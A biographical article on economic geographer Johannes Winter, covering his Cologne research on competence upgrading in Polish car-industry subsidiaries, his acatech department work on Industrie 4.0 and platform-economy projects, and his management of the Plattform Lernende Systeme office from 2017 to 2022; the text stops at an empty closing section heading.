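# Johannes Winter: career at acatech and the Plattform Lernende Systeme

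## Career in outline and doctoral research in Cologne

Johannes Winter is a German economic geographer who now helps to manage a research centre for artificial intelligence. From May 2017 to August 2022 he was the founding managing director of the Plattform Lernende Systeme (the name means "learning systems platform"), Germany's expert network on AI. He left that post in August 2022 and no longer speaks for the platform. The dates below come from his staff profile, the L3S Research Center's *Dr. Johannes Winter*:

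- 2008: doctorate in economic geography, University of Cologne
- before 2015: research assistant and executive assistant to Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of the software company SAP
- 2015 to August 2022: head of the technology department at acatech
- May 2017 to August 2022, alongside the acatech post: founding managing director of the Plattform Lernende Systeme
- today: Chief Strategy Officer and deputy managing director of the L3S Research Center in Hannover

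acatech is Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises government and the public on technology. The federal research ministry launched the platform in 2017 at acatech's suggestion, to bring together experts from science, industry and society, according to the Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives*. L3S is an AI research centre that Leibniz Universität Hannover and Technische Universität Braunschweig run jointly.

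Winter's research began with car factories. Gerpisa, an international network of car industry researchers, lists geography as his main discipline and economics as his second in its member profile, *Johannes Winter*. The profile dates from his years at the platform but still lists economic geography, industrial upgrading and global value chains among his main subjects, and AI among the secondary ones.

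### The Polish car industry project

Between 2004 and 2007, Winter and Martina Fuchs, both at Cologne's institute for economic and social geography, studied how foreign-owned car plants in Poland come to take on more demanding work. The publicly funded German Research Foundation supported the project. Winter and Fuchs (2008) summarized the results in a project report, *Kompetenzerwerb in Tochterbetrieben internationaler Unternehmen* (roughly, "How subsidiaries of international companies acquire competencies").

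They saw a gap in the existing research, which had mostly looked at relations between rich countries and the developing world or at investment among rich countries. The new market economies of Central and Eastern Europe fitted neither pattern. According to a 2007 conference paper, *Ausländische Tochterunternehmen zwischen zentraler Abhängigkeit und lokaler Selbstinitiative*, Poland had by then taken in more than 100 billion US dollars of foreign direct investment since its turn to a market economy, a third of it in industry. The car industry accounted for a quarter of that industrial investment.

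Low wages drew some of that money, as did nearby markets and customers. Winter and Fuchs were interested in what happened after a plant was set up. Geographers had tended to class Poland as a periphery, where western companies put standardised production while keeping the knowledge at home. If Polish plants were taking on more demanding tasks, that label was at least too coarse, and the surrounding regions might benefit too.

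Economic geographers call such a gain upgrading. Winter and Fuchs took over a scheme by the development researchers John Humphrey and Hubert Schmitz, who distinguished three kinds:

- process upgrading, where a plant improves its technical or organisational procedures
- product upgrading, where it makes new or higher-value products
- functional upgrading, where it gains a whole new area of activity, for instance a design department

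Humphrey and Schmitz later added a move into a different sector. Winter and Fuchs left this out because it is rare in the car industry.

They found the scheme useful but thought it drew too little on research into how firms internationalise and that its idea of a "competence" needed work. They proposed the concept of *Zuständigkeit*, or responsibility, which combines a task assigned to a plant with the plant's ability to carry it out. Both parts matter, because having engineers who could design a tool does little for a plant's standing if headquarters keeps tool design to itself, and a mandate helps little if nobody on site can fulfil it.

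The evidence came from in-depth interviews with managers in 32 companies. Winter (2006), in *The Division of competencies in corporate networks of the automobile industry*, described the procedure for one of these companies, Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division. The interviews took place in spring and summer 2005 and followed a prepared guide. Most were taped. Winter sorted the transcribed statements into categories such as the old division of tasks, the new one and the transition between them, and then mapped the links between the Polish and German sites.

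### How plants gained responsibilities

Winter and Fuchs mainly found that subsidiaries acquired competencies in quite different ways, some of them on their own initiative. They also found plants that fit a common view of large companies, in which subsidiaries passively receive tasks from headquarters. Winter (2008) treated the same subject in a book chapter, *Spatial division of competencies and local upgrading in the automotive industry*.

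Some plants won a large new responsibility at once, by competing in an internal tender or working well with a local customer. Others gained responsibilities gradually, as both headquarters and the plant came to see an advantage. For example, a plant with its own design department for toolmaking saves the group transport and communication costs.

Either way, local managers had to make their case with hard facts, because headquarters had good reasons to refuse. Keeping work at home makes quality easier to assure, protects company knowledge, keeps tasks close to experienced staff and brings economies of scale. The plants could best overcome these objections when a powerful customer nearby wanted the competence on site. Winter and Fuchs write that a direct supplier's competencies extend as far as the strong carmakers want. Even then, the parent company had to consent and the plant had to make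 an effort. Cheaper or more readily available engineers also helped, above all where companies set up or enlarged development centres.

In the most far-reaching case, a Polish subsidiary won a carmaker's tender for storing and delivering chemical substances. The substances were highly flammable, and both the state and the customer closely regulated their handling. Nobody in the parent group had experience with such work, so the subsidiary could not get the knowledge from headquarters. It learned step by step and developed expertise that no other site in the group had.

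Unusually, the subsidiary took on the responsibility before it had the ability, and a customer's demand started the process rather than a plan at headquarters. The usual argument for keeping work at home did not apply either, because there were no experienced staff there. But Winter and Fuchs call the case exceptional, and the knowledge concerned logistics rather than car design. The case proves that a subsidiary can know something its parent does not, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

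### Four types of plant

Winter and Fuchs derived four types of subsidiary from the interviews. The simplest is the "extended workbench", a site that assembles prefabricated parts close to the customer and delivers them just in time. It makes little itself, depends heavily on its customer and can decide almost nothing on its own, and its competencies stagnate.

Integrated production plants have moved beyond this to complex manufacturing and have gradually gained competencies, mostly in improving their processes. This group includes the carmakers in the sample (Volkswagen, General Motors with Opel, Fiat and Volvo), large makers of modules and components, and suppliers that had deepened their ties to local customers.

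Another set of production plants also does development work. These plants usually have a design department, adapt products to customers' wishes and help customers start production. Some run material tests or build prototypes with the corporate group's central research departments.

The technology centre has no production. It develops or adapts products for local customers or for departments at headquarters, but does not develop products independently on its own budget.

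Winter and Fuchs rated the four types as follows:

| | Assembly site | Integrated production plant | Production plant with development work | Technology centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development competencies | none | limited | high | high |
| Technical and organisational competencies | some | high | high | very high |
| Knowledge intensity of product and process | low | limited | high | high |
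| Variety of customers | low | high | high | high |
| Steering competencies | low | limited | limited | limited |
| Influence on headquarters' decisions | none | limited | limited | limited |

In the last two rows, technical skill rises steadily from left to right, while the power to steer rises only to "limited" once a plant moves beyond assembly and stays there. A Polish technology centre could be very good at engineering and still have no more say over the group's decisions than an ordinary production plant.

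Winter and Fuchs explain part of this by the nature of the tasks. Production, design and plant logistics move abroad fairly easily, but basic research and early-stage development stay in the home country because companies regard them as the source of their competitive advantage and fear that knowledge will leak to rivals. They concluded that "periphery" no longer described the Polish plants well and that "semi-periphery" might, if defined by the responsibilities each plant actually holds. *Competencies in subsidiaries of multinational companies* (Fuchs and Winter, 2008) covers the suppliers separately and discusses what drives and constrains the transfer of tasks from headquarters to a plant abroad.

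### Volkswagen in Poznań

The best documented example of upgrading in this work is the Volkswagen plant in Poznań, which Winter analysed in 2006. Volkswagen founded it in 1993 to assemble Škoda cars and the T4 van from kits, mainly to save on labour costs, taxes and customs duties. Between 2001 and 2006 the group invested about 600 million euros in the site. It built a body shop and a paint shop, installed a new production line for two models and enlarged the foundry. The German plants supplied know-how, and the plant in Poznań cooperated with the city's technical university. When Winter wrote, the plant employed 4,700 people and made 122,000 vehicles a year.

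To describe the change, Winter divided a company's competencies into four fields: research and development, manufacturing, organisation, and steering. He added a fifth, interaction, which runs through the others. Poznań had gained in manufacturing and organisation. Control of the brand remained in Hannover, the division's lead plant, as did research and development, in cooperation with group headquarters in Wolfsburg.

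In spring 2005 Volkswagen announced that it would move part of its van production back from Poznań to Hannover, although the Polish plant had just reported record sales of 1.7 billion euros. The move freed space in Poznań for a new version of its delivery van and filled idle capacity in Hannover. Winter took this as evidence that internationalisation does not have to divide regions into winners and losers, because a corporate group can distribute competencies so that both sites gain.

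That is a lot to conclude from one company, and much of what Winter described was still only planned in 2006. Hannover had yet to receive two new models, and an extension in Poznań still needed public approval. Winter acknowledged drawbacks, including early retirement in Hannover and continued pressure on Poznań from cheaper locations further east. He also warned against treating such returns as a trend, citing a count by the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research of about six moves out of Germany for every move back between 2001 and 2003.

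### Regional politics and the limits of the evidence

Winter and Fuchs had expected proximity to matter, as economic geographers tend to. It did between suppliers and their customers, because engineers who adapt a product together need to meet and share unwritten knowledge. But they were surprised by how little regional politicians and other outside bodies contributed. They found a single case in Poland in which cooperation with a regional university led to an innovative tool, which markedly raised the plant's productivity. Elsewhere, such bodies had only loose links with company decision-makers, especially where managers thought their workers' skills were sufficient. Fuchs had earlier seen stronger local networks around the export factories of northern Mexico, but only where the companies took a keen interest in training or technical cooperation.

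Winter and Fuchs base their practical advice on this finding. Regional governments can help to attract a plant but have very little influence on what it learns later, so by choosing which type of investor to subsidise, they largely settle which skills the local labour market will need. This is somewhat overstated, because if plants can branch off from their original path, as the same report maintains, the choice of investor cannot settle everything. Political intervention can still matter. In the Volkswagen case, Winter held that the German site had stabilised only because the trade union made concessions and the state government intervened, although this concerned keeping work at an established plant in the group's home country rather than helping a foreign subsidiary to learn.

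Winter and Fuchs found only one case of lost competence among the 32 companies. They did not name the company, but their description matches Volkswagen Poznań, a Polish plant that returned production orders to Germany to make room for a new one, so even this loss was an exchange. They suggested that they found no other cases because "losers" do not like to give interviews and because the Polish car industry was growing at the time. Both explanations suggest that the sample leans towards success, so the results may not apply more widely. Managers who describe how their own plant rose also have some reason to credit local initiative, a difficulty that Winter and Fuchs do not raise.

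The two authors would have liked a quantitative test but thought it barely practicable, since companies treat such information as sensitive. They also doubted that the results would transfer directly to other industries, because car production splits easily into modules, demands unusually high quality and ties up a great deal of capital. The typology is therefore best read as a description of the outcomes that were possible in Polish car plants during a boom, without an estimate of how common each one was.

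### Hierarchy and heterarchy

Winter gave the argument its most general form in *Upgrading of TNC subsidiaries* (2010; "TNC" stands for transnational corporation). He argued that the distribution of competencies inside car companies should be viewed as a heterarchy, a term the management scholar Gunnar Hedlund had applied to multinational companies in 1986. In a hierarchy, headquarters assigns each site a fixed, separate role and passes instructions down, whereas in a heterarchy responsibilities are spread across several sites and a subsidiary may take the lead in a field where it is strong. Winter argued that this leaves room for subsidiaries to upgrade, whether through foreign investment, through knowledge transfer within the group, or by acquiring competencies themselves.

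This is a stronger claim than the project's own results support. The chemicals contract is a good example of heterarchy, but Winter and Fuchs had described in their report how plants widen their room for manoeuvre while the company remains more or less hierarchical. In 2006 Winter had also stressed that headquarters can take back any competence it has delegated, so a subsidiary can gain real responsibilities without becoming the equal of headquarters.

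Later research leaves much the same question open. Domański, Micek and colleagues, in *Automotive industry*, describe Poland as Europe's second-largest exporter of car components after Germany and see a trend towards more complex products, as the upgrading thesis would predict. They also find that domestic producers generally play a secondary role. Krzywdzinski, in *Die Rolle von Niedriglohnperipherien in den globalen Wertschöpfungsketten der Automobilindustrie*, reports that the prevailing thesis in comparative research on capitalism is sceptical, holding that Central and Eastern Europe has become a "dependent market economy" dominated by multinational companies. The two findings are compatible, because plants can become more capable while decisions are still made abroad.

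The title of Winter's book on the project, *Zwischen Hierarchie und Heterarchie* ("Between hierarchy and heterarchy"), describes this middle position better than the 2010 article does. Its subtitle refers to changes of competence in the Polish subsidiaries of international car companies. The project report of November 2008 lists the book as in press for 2009 and cites it for the four types of plant. The L3S Research Center gives the title of his 2008 doctoral thesis in English, as "Industrial upgrading in the automotive industry". The book is probably the published version of the thesis, since the subject matches, the book was due the year after the thesis, and German universities normally require doctoral candidates to publish their dissertations. However, neither L3S nor the project report identifies the two as the same work, and the English title is not a translation of the German one.

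## Work on Industrie 4.0 and digital business models at acatech

Winter moved from car plants to digital policy as an assistant to Henning Kagermann. The public record does not show when he joined acatech. The L3S Research Center gives no starting year for his work with Kagermann and mentions acatech only in connection with the post he took up in 2015. According to acatech's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), Kagermann stepped down as one of its two presidents in May 2018 after almost nine years, so his term began in 2009. If Winter assisted him at acatech, which seems likely, he joined between 2009 and 2015.

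In that post he headed the technology department, which covered AI, Industrie 4.0 and the platform economy (business done through shared online platforms such as marketplaces), according to his Gerpisa profile. acatech had begun two large projects on Industrie 4.0 and the platform economy under Kagermann, before Winter ran the department.

### The origin of Industrie 4.0

Industrie 4.0 is the German programme and slogan for connecting factories, machines and products through the internet. In such a factory, an individual customer's order directs production and the supply chain. Machines configure and diagnose themselves, and production is flexible enough to make a single item. In *Towards a Data-Driven Platform Economy*, Kagermann (2016) described the change as a move from central control to decentralised self-organisation.

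L3S calls Kagermann the father of Industrie 4.0, but many others helped turn the idea into a programme. Kagermann's timeline starts in 2011 with agendaCPS, a research agenda for "cyber-physical systems", which are machines, tools and cars that software connects to a network. In *Germany's Industry 4.0 strategy*, Schroeder traces the term's popularity in Germany to the role of manufacturing there. People abroad tend to speak of "digitalisation" or a "second machine age" instead.

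### How the project became government policy

Industrie 4.0 went through five stages:

1. **A government project.** The federal government adopted Industrie 4.0 in the action plan for its High-Tech Strategy 2020. The aim was to make Germany a leading supplier of cyber-physical production systems by 2020, as Plattform Industrie 4.0's *Neue Chancen für unsere Produktion* (2014) recounts.
2. **A working group.** The research ministry's Industry-Science Research Alliance set up a working group, and acatech coordinated it. Kagermann chaired it with Siegfried Dais of the engineering company Bosch. acatech's *Industrie 4.0* lists five subgroups, on the smart factory, the real environment, the economic environment, people and work, and technology.
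3. **Recommendations.** The group presented provisional recommendations to state secretaries from the research and economics ministries in Berlin on 2 October 2012. It gave its final report to Chancellor Angela Merkel at the Hannover trade fair on 8 April 2013.
4. **A platform.** One day later three trade associations founded the Plattform Industrie 4.0 to coordinate the work. They were BITKOM for the digital industry, VDMA for mechanical engineering and ZVEI for the electrical industry.
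5. **A government programme.** The government made Industrie 4.0 a central focus of its Digital Agenda, as the economics ministry, the BMWi, wrote in a memorandum on the platform. Kagermann dates a second Plattform Industrie 4.0 to 2015. By March 2017 four federal ministries (economics, research, interior and labour) were taking part in its working groups, and an office organised its work.

The government had therefore chosen the subject before the experts wrote their recommendations. Five officials from the two ministries that received the provisional recommendations had sat in the working group as guests. The group's members included managers from BMW, Daimler, Deutsche Telekom and other large companies, professors, trade associations and the German trade union federation.

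Under this arrangement, the people who must carry out a recommendation are more likely to do so because they helped to write it. The arrangement is less suited to finding out whether the goal was right. Many of the companies involved stood to gain from public support for industrial technology.

acatech kept a role after the handover. It coordinated the new platform's scientific advisory committee, which first met in June 2013 and brought together professors of production and automation, information science, law and the sociology of work. The committee's spokesperson also sat on the platform's steering committee. acatech later called itself the driving force behind the launch of Industrie 4.0. That is its own assessment, but it did coordinate both the working group and the committee that followed.

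### Smart Service Welt

The second project, Smart Service Welt ("smart service world"), dealt with what happens to connected products after they leave the factory. Kagermann chaired its working group with Frank Riemensperger of the consulting firm Accenture. The group published two acatech reports titled *Smart Service Welt*, an interim one in 2014 and a final one in 2015.

The working group asked how manufacturers could earn money from the data their products generate. It estimated that there were about 15 billion connected products worldwide in 2015 and expected 30 billion by 2020. A company can analyse the data from such products, combine them with data from other sources and sell a service based on the result. A compressor maker, for instance, could sell compressed gas as customers need it instead of selling the machines.

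Few manufacturers can do this alone, because a customer may want a combination of products and services from several companies. The group therefore expected platforms to become decisive, and it distinguished three levels:

- networked physical platforms, which are the connected products themselves, such as a car or a production machine
- software-defined platforms, which collect and process the products' data and make them independent of particular hardware
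- service platforms, where companies combine their offers under common rules and sell them

The interim report illustrates this with charging stations for electric cars. At first, an operator serves only drivers who have a contract with it. It then joins a service platform that combines data from its own stations and those of other operators. With a payment system that works across Europe, any driver can charge at any station, and find and reserve one by phone. Other companies can offer further services on the same marketplace.

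The working group also saw a threat in these platforms. If an intermediary controls both the contact with the customer and the data from the product, it knows what the customer wants and can choose whose machine to use, so a leading manufacturer becomes an interchangeable supplier. acatech repeated the warning in a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, saying that large IT companies could push between industrial firms and their customers. In his 2016 talk, Kagermann added that platform growth reinforces itself because each new participant makes a platform more useful to the others, which puts late entrants at a disadvantage.

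The mechanism is plausible, but the examples in the final report support it unevenly. The most detailed case is the mail-order company Otto, which used software from the start-up Blue Yonder to forecast sales for each of its more than two million products. The software drew on about 200 variables, including the previous year's sales, advertising and the weather, and improved forecast accuracy by 20 to 40 percent, depending on the type of product. The case shows that data analysis can pay off in retail, but not that a machine maker can earn money from data about its machines or that an intermediary would displace one that did not try.

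The group also cited a survey of large German companies by Accenture and the newspaper *Die Welt*. Only one company in five reported a strong focus on smart products and services, while four in ten were not working on them at all. Almost 80 percent hardly cooperated with other firms on digitalisation. The group took these figures as a sign that Germany was too slow. They could also mean that many companies did not yet see a profitable use. As a consultancy, Accenture had a commercial interest in companies seeing digitalisation as urgent.

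The final report made four recommendations:

- a platform led by business, on which companies and research institutes would test digital platforms together before competing with one another
- a second platform, initiated by the federal government, for public debate, better legal conditions and help for small and medium-sized companies
- joint research by science and industry on reusable software, business models, security, skills and the organisation of work
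- a single European digital market, including agreement on the European data protection regulation by 2016 at the latest

The group hoped that by 2025 German and European firms would run the leading platforms, productivity in German manufacturing would have risen by more than 30 percent, and public dialogue would have resolved the tension between privacy and IT security.

### Objections to the platform argument

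*Plattformökonomie* (2020), from the German free-market think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, argued instead that policymakers should keep trusting in innovation driven by competition and concentrate on a sensible legal framework. On this view, a government worried about foreign intermediaries should make it easier for rivals to challenge them and let companies choose their business models. The paper also described public debate as having swung from euphoria about platforms to hostility.

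The 2015 recommendations partly answer this objection. Business was to lead the first platform, cooperation there was to be limited to pre-competitive work, and a single European market is a legal framework that helps new competitors grow. The two positions differ more over which companies should succeed. The working group wanted German and European companies to operate the platforms and supply their critical components, and open competition might not produce that result.

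It is also unclear how far the argument, which drew on the success of online marketplaces, applies to factories. *Plattformen*, a study by the Bavarian business association vbw, found that most German industrial companies already used platforms for their core business. Most of these were transaction platforms, which bring buyers and sellers together, while data-driven platforms were a clear minority. Many platforms were still in the investment phase. Industry had therefore adopted platforms, but mostly not the kind that Smart Service Welt had expected. This result is equally consistent with slow progress and a mistaken prediction.

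The difficulty is partly that "platform" covers several kinds of business. In *Industrieplattformen*, Dolata (2024) distinguishes cloud infrastructure, platforms that connect machines in production, marketplaces between companies, and platforms for research and development. A firm that rents cloud storage faces a different risk from one that sells its machines through another company's marketplace, so a general warning about intermediaries is of limited use to either.

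### acatech's projects while Winter headed the department

The economics ministry and acatech had launched Smart Service Welt as the government's second strategic project after Industrie 4.0. acatech continued it with a project that ran from November 2015 to December 2018. According to acatech's *Digital service platforms*, the project aimed to find out what makes smart services succeed in manufacturing, logistics, energy and healthcare. acatech judged that Germany was Europe's leading platform operator but far behind the United States.

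The project was more practical than the earlier reports. acatech used nine practical examples to show how companies design smart services, according to a press release distributed by the science news service idw. It also produced a free online course and proposed an "onboarding factory" for smaller companies. A company would examine its business model in workshops and then use the results to build a prototype service, with advice from established firms, researchers and public bodies. The proposal addressed a weakness that the 2015 survey had not explained. Smaller firms may lack the staff or money for such experiments even when they see their value.

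acatech also continued to work on Industrie 4.0, studying how countries could cooperate on its norms and standards. Standards matter because equipment from different companies can work in one network only if it can exchange data. The economics ministry funded the study, which drew on about 150 interviews with experts from China, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and Germany. Kagermann presented the results in Munich in November 2016.

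In the same talk, Kagermann outlined a way for companies to share data without losing control of it. Standard contracts would set out who may see and use the data. Internal connectors would make a company's data available, and external connectors would exchange it with trusted partners. In its 2018 annual report, acatech called for a European community for open data exchange under common rules. The key question, in its view, was who would develop the "operating system" of the platform economy and so gain influence over the business models built on it.

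### Winter's role and his own writing

These projects fell within the subjects of Winter's department or prepared the ground for them, but the main reports do not credit him. The imprint of Forschungsunion/acatech's *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0* (2013) lists Ariane Hellinger and Veronika Stumpf as editors, with help from Christian Kobsda. acatech's lists of the working group's members and the report's authors do not include Winter either. For Smart Service Welt, he is absent from the imprint of the interim report and from the imprint, member list and author list of the final report. He is also not listed as a member of the expert groups for the follow-up project.

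Winter's posts alone are not evidence that he shaped the recommendations, and the credit for them belongs to the people named. As executive assistant, he could have prepared the chairman's work without signing it, and as head of department he could have supervised a project without joining its expert groups.

Winter was the sole author of the book chapter "Europa und die Plattformökonomie" ("Europe and the platform economy"). According to its subtitle, the chapter explains how data-driven business models change value chains. It appeared in the business models section of a German volume on digital services. Its subject is close to that of Smart Service Welt, but this does not show that the working group's conclusions were his.

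Winter and Kagermann wrote "Die zweite Welle der Digitalisierung. Deutschlands Chance" ("The second wave of digitalisation: Germany's opportunity"), a chapter in a volume on Germany's place in the world. Kagermann used the same phrase in an article of his own. In *Künstliche Intelligenz gestalten*, he argued that Germany could move to the front in this second wave with targeted support, but only if it also led in AI. He added that AI systems make decisions in the limited sense that they react on their own, while people set the goals and limits. Kagermann is the only named author of that article, so it doesn't necessarily reflect Winter's views.

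This work is only modestly linked to Winter's doctoral research. His Gerpisa profile lists Industrie 4.0 among his main research subjects, alongside those from his Cologne years, and data-driven business models among the secondary ones. The chapter on Europe returns to value chains in its subtitle. Winter thus presented the old and new subjects as parts of one field, but neither the profile nor the subtitle shows him applying his findings about Polish car plants to digital platforms.

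## Running the office of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2017 to 2022

From May 2017 Winter headed the office of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, which coordinated the work of some 200 unpaid experts.

### How the platform came about

acatech was not alone in suggesting the platform to the research ministry. An expert forum on autonomous systems did so too, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten*, its progress report of December 2020. The forum belonged to the Hightech-Forum, a body that advised the federal government on innovation policy.

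The "Lernende Systeme" (learning systems) in the platform's name are machines, robots and software that learn from data to carry out a task described only in abstract terms, without anyone programming each step. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2018) gave this definition in a flyer that named Winter as the contact.

The platform's experts were already at work when the federal government adopted Germany's AI strategy in November 2018. They therefore had an opportunity to influence it, though the dates alone do not show that they did. With Industrie 4.0, by contrast, the government had made the subject official policy before experts wrote the recommendations.

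Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform* lists the aims the founders gave the platform. Its members were to encourage public debate about AI, bring together different views as an "independent broker", strengthen skills, prompt joint research and help make Germany a leading supplier of the technology. These aims can conflict, because an open debate may lead people to reject a use of AI that a German company would like to sell.

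### The steering committee

The steering committee sets the platform's strategy and chooses its topics. According to the platform's *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020), the research minister and an acatech president co-chair the committee, and the ministry appointed all its members.

The chairs changed several times while Winter ran the office. In May 2018 they were the minister Anja Karliczek and Dieter Spath of acatech. Karl-Heinz Streibich, a former chief executive of Software AG, then replaced Spath, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Change to joint leadership*. Bettina Stark-Watzinger and Jan Wörner later succeeded Karliczek and Streibich.

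For the period when Karliczek and Streibich were chairs, acatech's *Lernende Systeme* lists ten other members. Seven came from companies: Continental, Otto Bock, RapidMiner, Webdata Solutions, Infineon, Bosch and Accenture. The Accenture member was Frank Riemensperger, who had chaired the Smart Service Welt working group with Kagermann. The other three came from the University of Tübingen, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft (a research organisation) and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). No trade union or consumer organisation had a seat.

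### The working groups

The experts did most of their work in seven groups. Four dealt with questions that arise wherever AI is used, and three with particular fields of application. The table combines the subjects in the 2018 flyer with the group leaders in the 2020 progress report:

| Working group | Main subjects | Where the two leaders worked in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological enablers and data science | technologies and skills that learning systems require | TU Dortmund; TU Berlin |
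| Work, qualifications and human-machine interaction | how workers can benefit, and what they need to learn | University of Augsburg; a Fraunhofer institute |
| IT security, privacy, law and ethics | protection from attack, liability, giving up human control to machines | University of Tübingen; Karlsruhe Institute of Technology |
| Business model innovation | products and services based on data | University of Oldenburg; the company ValueWorks |
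| Mobility and intelligent transport systems | road safety, traffic flow and the legal questions they raise | German Aerospace Center; Bosch |
| Health, medical technology and care | diagnosis, robot assistants, patients' data | the Charité hospital in Berlin; Drägerwerk, a maker of medical equipment |
| Hostile environments | robots in the deep sea, in space and on contaminated sites | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and a Fraunhofer institute; University of Bremen and DFKI |

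Companies had less weight in the groups than on the steering committee. Only three of the 14 group leaders worked for a company. Six trade union officials sat in the groups on work, on law and ethics, and on business models. The health group included representatives of patients' organisations and of the Catholic charity Caritas. The head of a state data protection authority belonged to the group on security and law.

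Large companies could still have people in many parts of the platform. The chipmaker Infineon had employees in five of the seven groups, and its chief executive, Reinhard Ploss, sat on the steering committee.

### The office and Winter's part in it

The office was based at acatech in Munich, with a branch in Berlin. Its staff coordinated the groups' work, passed information between members and answered enquiries from companies, politicians, researchers and the press. The ministry and the steering committee set the general direction, the members provided the expertise, and the office scheduled the resulting meetings, publications and events.

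In its 2020 progress report, the Plattform Lernende Systeme put its office staff at seven full-time equivalents. The accompanying list has 13 names, including two people who had left that year. Winter was head and Thomas Schmidt his deputy. The others were six scientific officers, three people for publications and press work, and two team assistants. Seven full-time positions amount to about one for every 28 members, or one per working group with none left for press work and management. Winter also ran a department at acatech, so he can hardly have worked full-time for the platform.

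Winter did not sit on the steering committee or belong to any working group. The progress report lists him, with acatech as his employer, among the people who supported the groups. His formal role was therefore to organise the experts' work, while others decided the platform's direction. Such an office still has some influence, because it helps determine which papers get finished and how the public hears about them. The platform's descriptions of the office do not make clear how Winter used that influence.

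### How a paper came about

According to the 2018 flyer, experts from different disciplines and industries first discussed a question in their group. They then developed concrete scenarios of how people might use AI and derived recommendations, guides or roadmaps from them. The group leaders also met to coordinate their plans, for example at a workshop in February 2020 on the groups' main subjects.

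The work on certification shows how a subject could move from the platform's specialists in ethics and security to the minister's own steering committee within a year. Certification means that an independent body checks an AI system against agreed criteria. In 2020 Jessica Heesen, co-leader of the group on security, law and ethics, and others edited a short discussion paper on it. In November of that year her group and the one on technological enablers published a longer joint white paper with proposals. The steering committee took up certification in a position paper the same month.

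The business model group wrote a white paper with the mobility group on travel and transport, and another with the health group on how to finance medical AI. These collaborations brought together people who know a technology or a market and people who know the setting where the technology will be used.

### What the platform published

The platform's main products in Winter's time were:

- **White papers.** Subjects included data management, how companies should introduce AI, and the effect of AI on leadership at work.
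- **Application scenarios.** These are short illustrated accounts of a possible future use. One deals with cancer treatment, another with robots in rescue operations, and a third follows a traveller called Carla through a connected transport system.
- **The AI map.** This online map shows where in Germany people develop or use AI. It had more than 800 examples of applications in September 2020 and over 1,100 by the next progress report.
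- **Brochures.** These explain a subject for practitioners, such as AI in smaller companies or AI and sustainability.
- **Events.** Members spoke at the platform's own events and elsewhere. Tobias Hesse of the mobility group, for instance, joined a panel on self-driving cars at the CeBIT computer fair in 2018.
- **Progress reports.** The office itself compiled these overviews of the groups' results and of AI research in Germany.

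The platform's next progress report, *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*, is dated 2022 in its suggested citation and May 2023 in its imprint. It lists the same seven application scenarios as the 2020 report, all of which first appeared in 2019, but considerably more white papers. The experts had evidently moved from imagining uses of AI towards examining the conditions for introducing it, although the 2018 flyer had presented scenarios as the starting point for recommendations.

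### An example: AI for smaller companies

On 24 September 2020 acatech announced that the platform had produced a website on AI for small and medium-sized companies (*AI for SMEs*, 2020). The headline refers to guidelines, which is slightly misleading because guides were only part of what the website offered.

The project was started because many such companies did not know what they could do with their own data. acatech cited a 2019 Saarland University survey of 200 medium-sized companies with annual sales of 10 to 50 million euros. Only a third were engaging with AI, and 13 percent rated their own knowledge as advanced. acatech used these figures to describe German companies, but the survey covered the whole of Europe. acatech added that smaller firms probably knew even less, which is plausible, but the survey had not measured this.

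The platform used its members' expertise to explain what matters when a company introduces AI and which common mistakes to avoid. The website illustrated this with existing applications. One system helps bakeries plan daily sales, another checks the quality of high-precision components, and a third helps online dealers find the best price for their goods. All three address a narrow, familiar problem and need data the company may already have, so they are better models for a small firm than a fully automated factory.

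Another part of the website covered networks in which companies, customers and technology providers share data to develop new business models. The platform had published a brochure on such networks two months earlier, so existing work also reached a second audience through the website. Finally, the office listed free workshops, advice centres and public funding programmes in one place. This was perhaps the most useful service, because a company with no AI specialist would struggle to find its way through the many offers. By 2022 the platform counted 44 public programmes for AI in smaller companies and 103 publicly funded transfer centres, which help businesses to apply research.

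In June 2021 the platform followed the website with a brochure, *KI im Mittelstand* ("AI in medium-sized companies"). It is hard to tell how much either achieved. In its next progress report, the platform still found many businesses hesitant to use AI. Hesitant companies may lack money or skilled staff as well as information, so this finding does not show that the website failed. Measuring its effect would require data on how many firms used it and what they did afterwards.

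### Winter's own statements and the platform's positions

A limited search found no signed article, interview or talk on AI by Winter from his years at the platform, and so none of his own views on German and European competitiveness, data sharing, trustworthy AI, regulation or the risks of advanced AI. He may well have spoken or written about these subjects, since answering the press was part of his office's job. The announcement of the website for smaller companies does not quote him, and three of his staff edited the 2020 progress report.

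The platform's positions are easier to find, but they are the views of the people who signed them. The steering committee's position paper of November 2020 covers most of these subjects. The committee argued that AI makes an economy more resilient and competitive, for instance by monitoring machines remotely or improving complex supply chains. The COVID-19 pandemic had also shown that AI is of little help where suitable training data are missing or networks are too slow. The committee therefore called for open European data spaces in which companies can exchange data securely, and for independent cloud infrastructure.

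The committee held that a trustworthy AI system must be lawful, ethical and robust against faults and manipulation. Certification could help establish this, but the committee warned that too much regulation would hold back innovation. With so many company executives, it had an obvious interest in light rules, but it accepted outside checks in principle. Streibich, its co-chair, said people should understand AI well enough to make an informed decision to reject it.

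The platform's experts mainly discussed risks from particular uses of AI. By 2022 the group on security, law and ethics had published white papers on AI and elections, preventing misuse, and the "criticality" of AI systems, meaning how much harm they could do in a given setting. The 2020 progress report classed every AI system then technically possible as "weak AI", which solves problems only within a limited context. That helps explain why the report concentrated on data protection, liability and transparency.

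The next report, published after Winter had left, focused more on general-purpose systems. In a guest article, Ute Schmid, co-leader of the group on technological enablers, described "foundation models", large neural networks that are trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text, images or video and can then perform many tasks. She thought even the most complex models were still less flexible than human thought.

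Schmid also counted Germany among the leaders in language technology, but noted that organisations in the United States and China had already achieved impressive results with large language models. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, because large models were becoming the basis of language technology. A more recent edition, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *PLS Fortschrittsbericht 2024 2025* (2025), explains artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-like abilities.

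### Independence and effect

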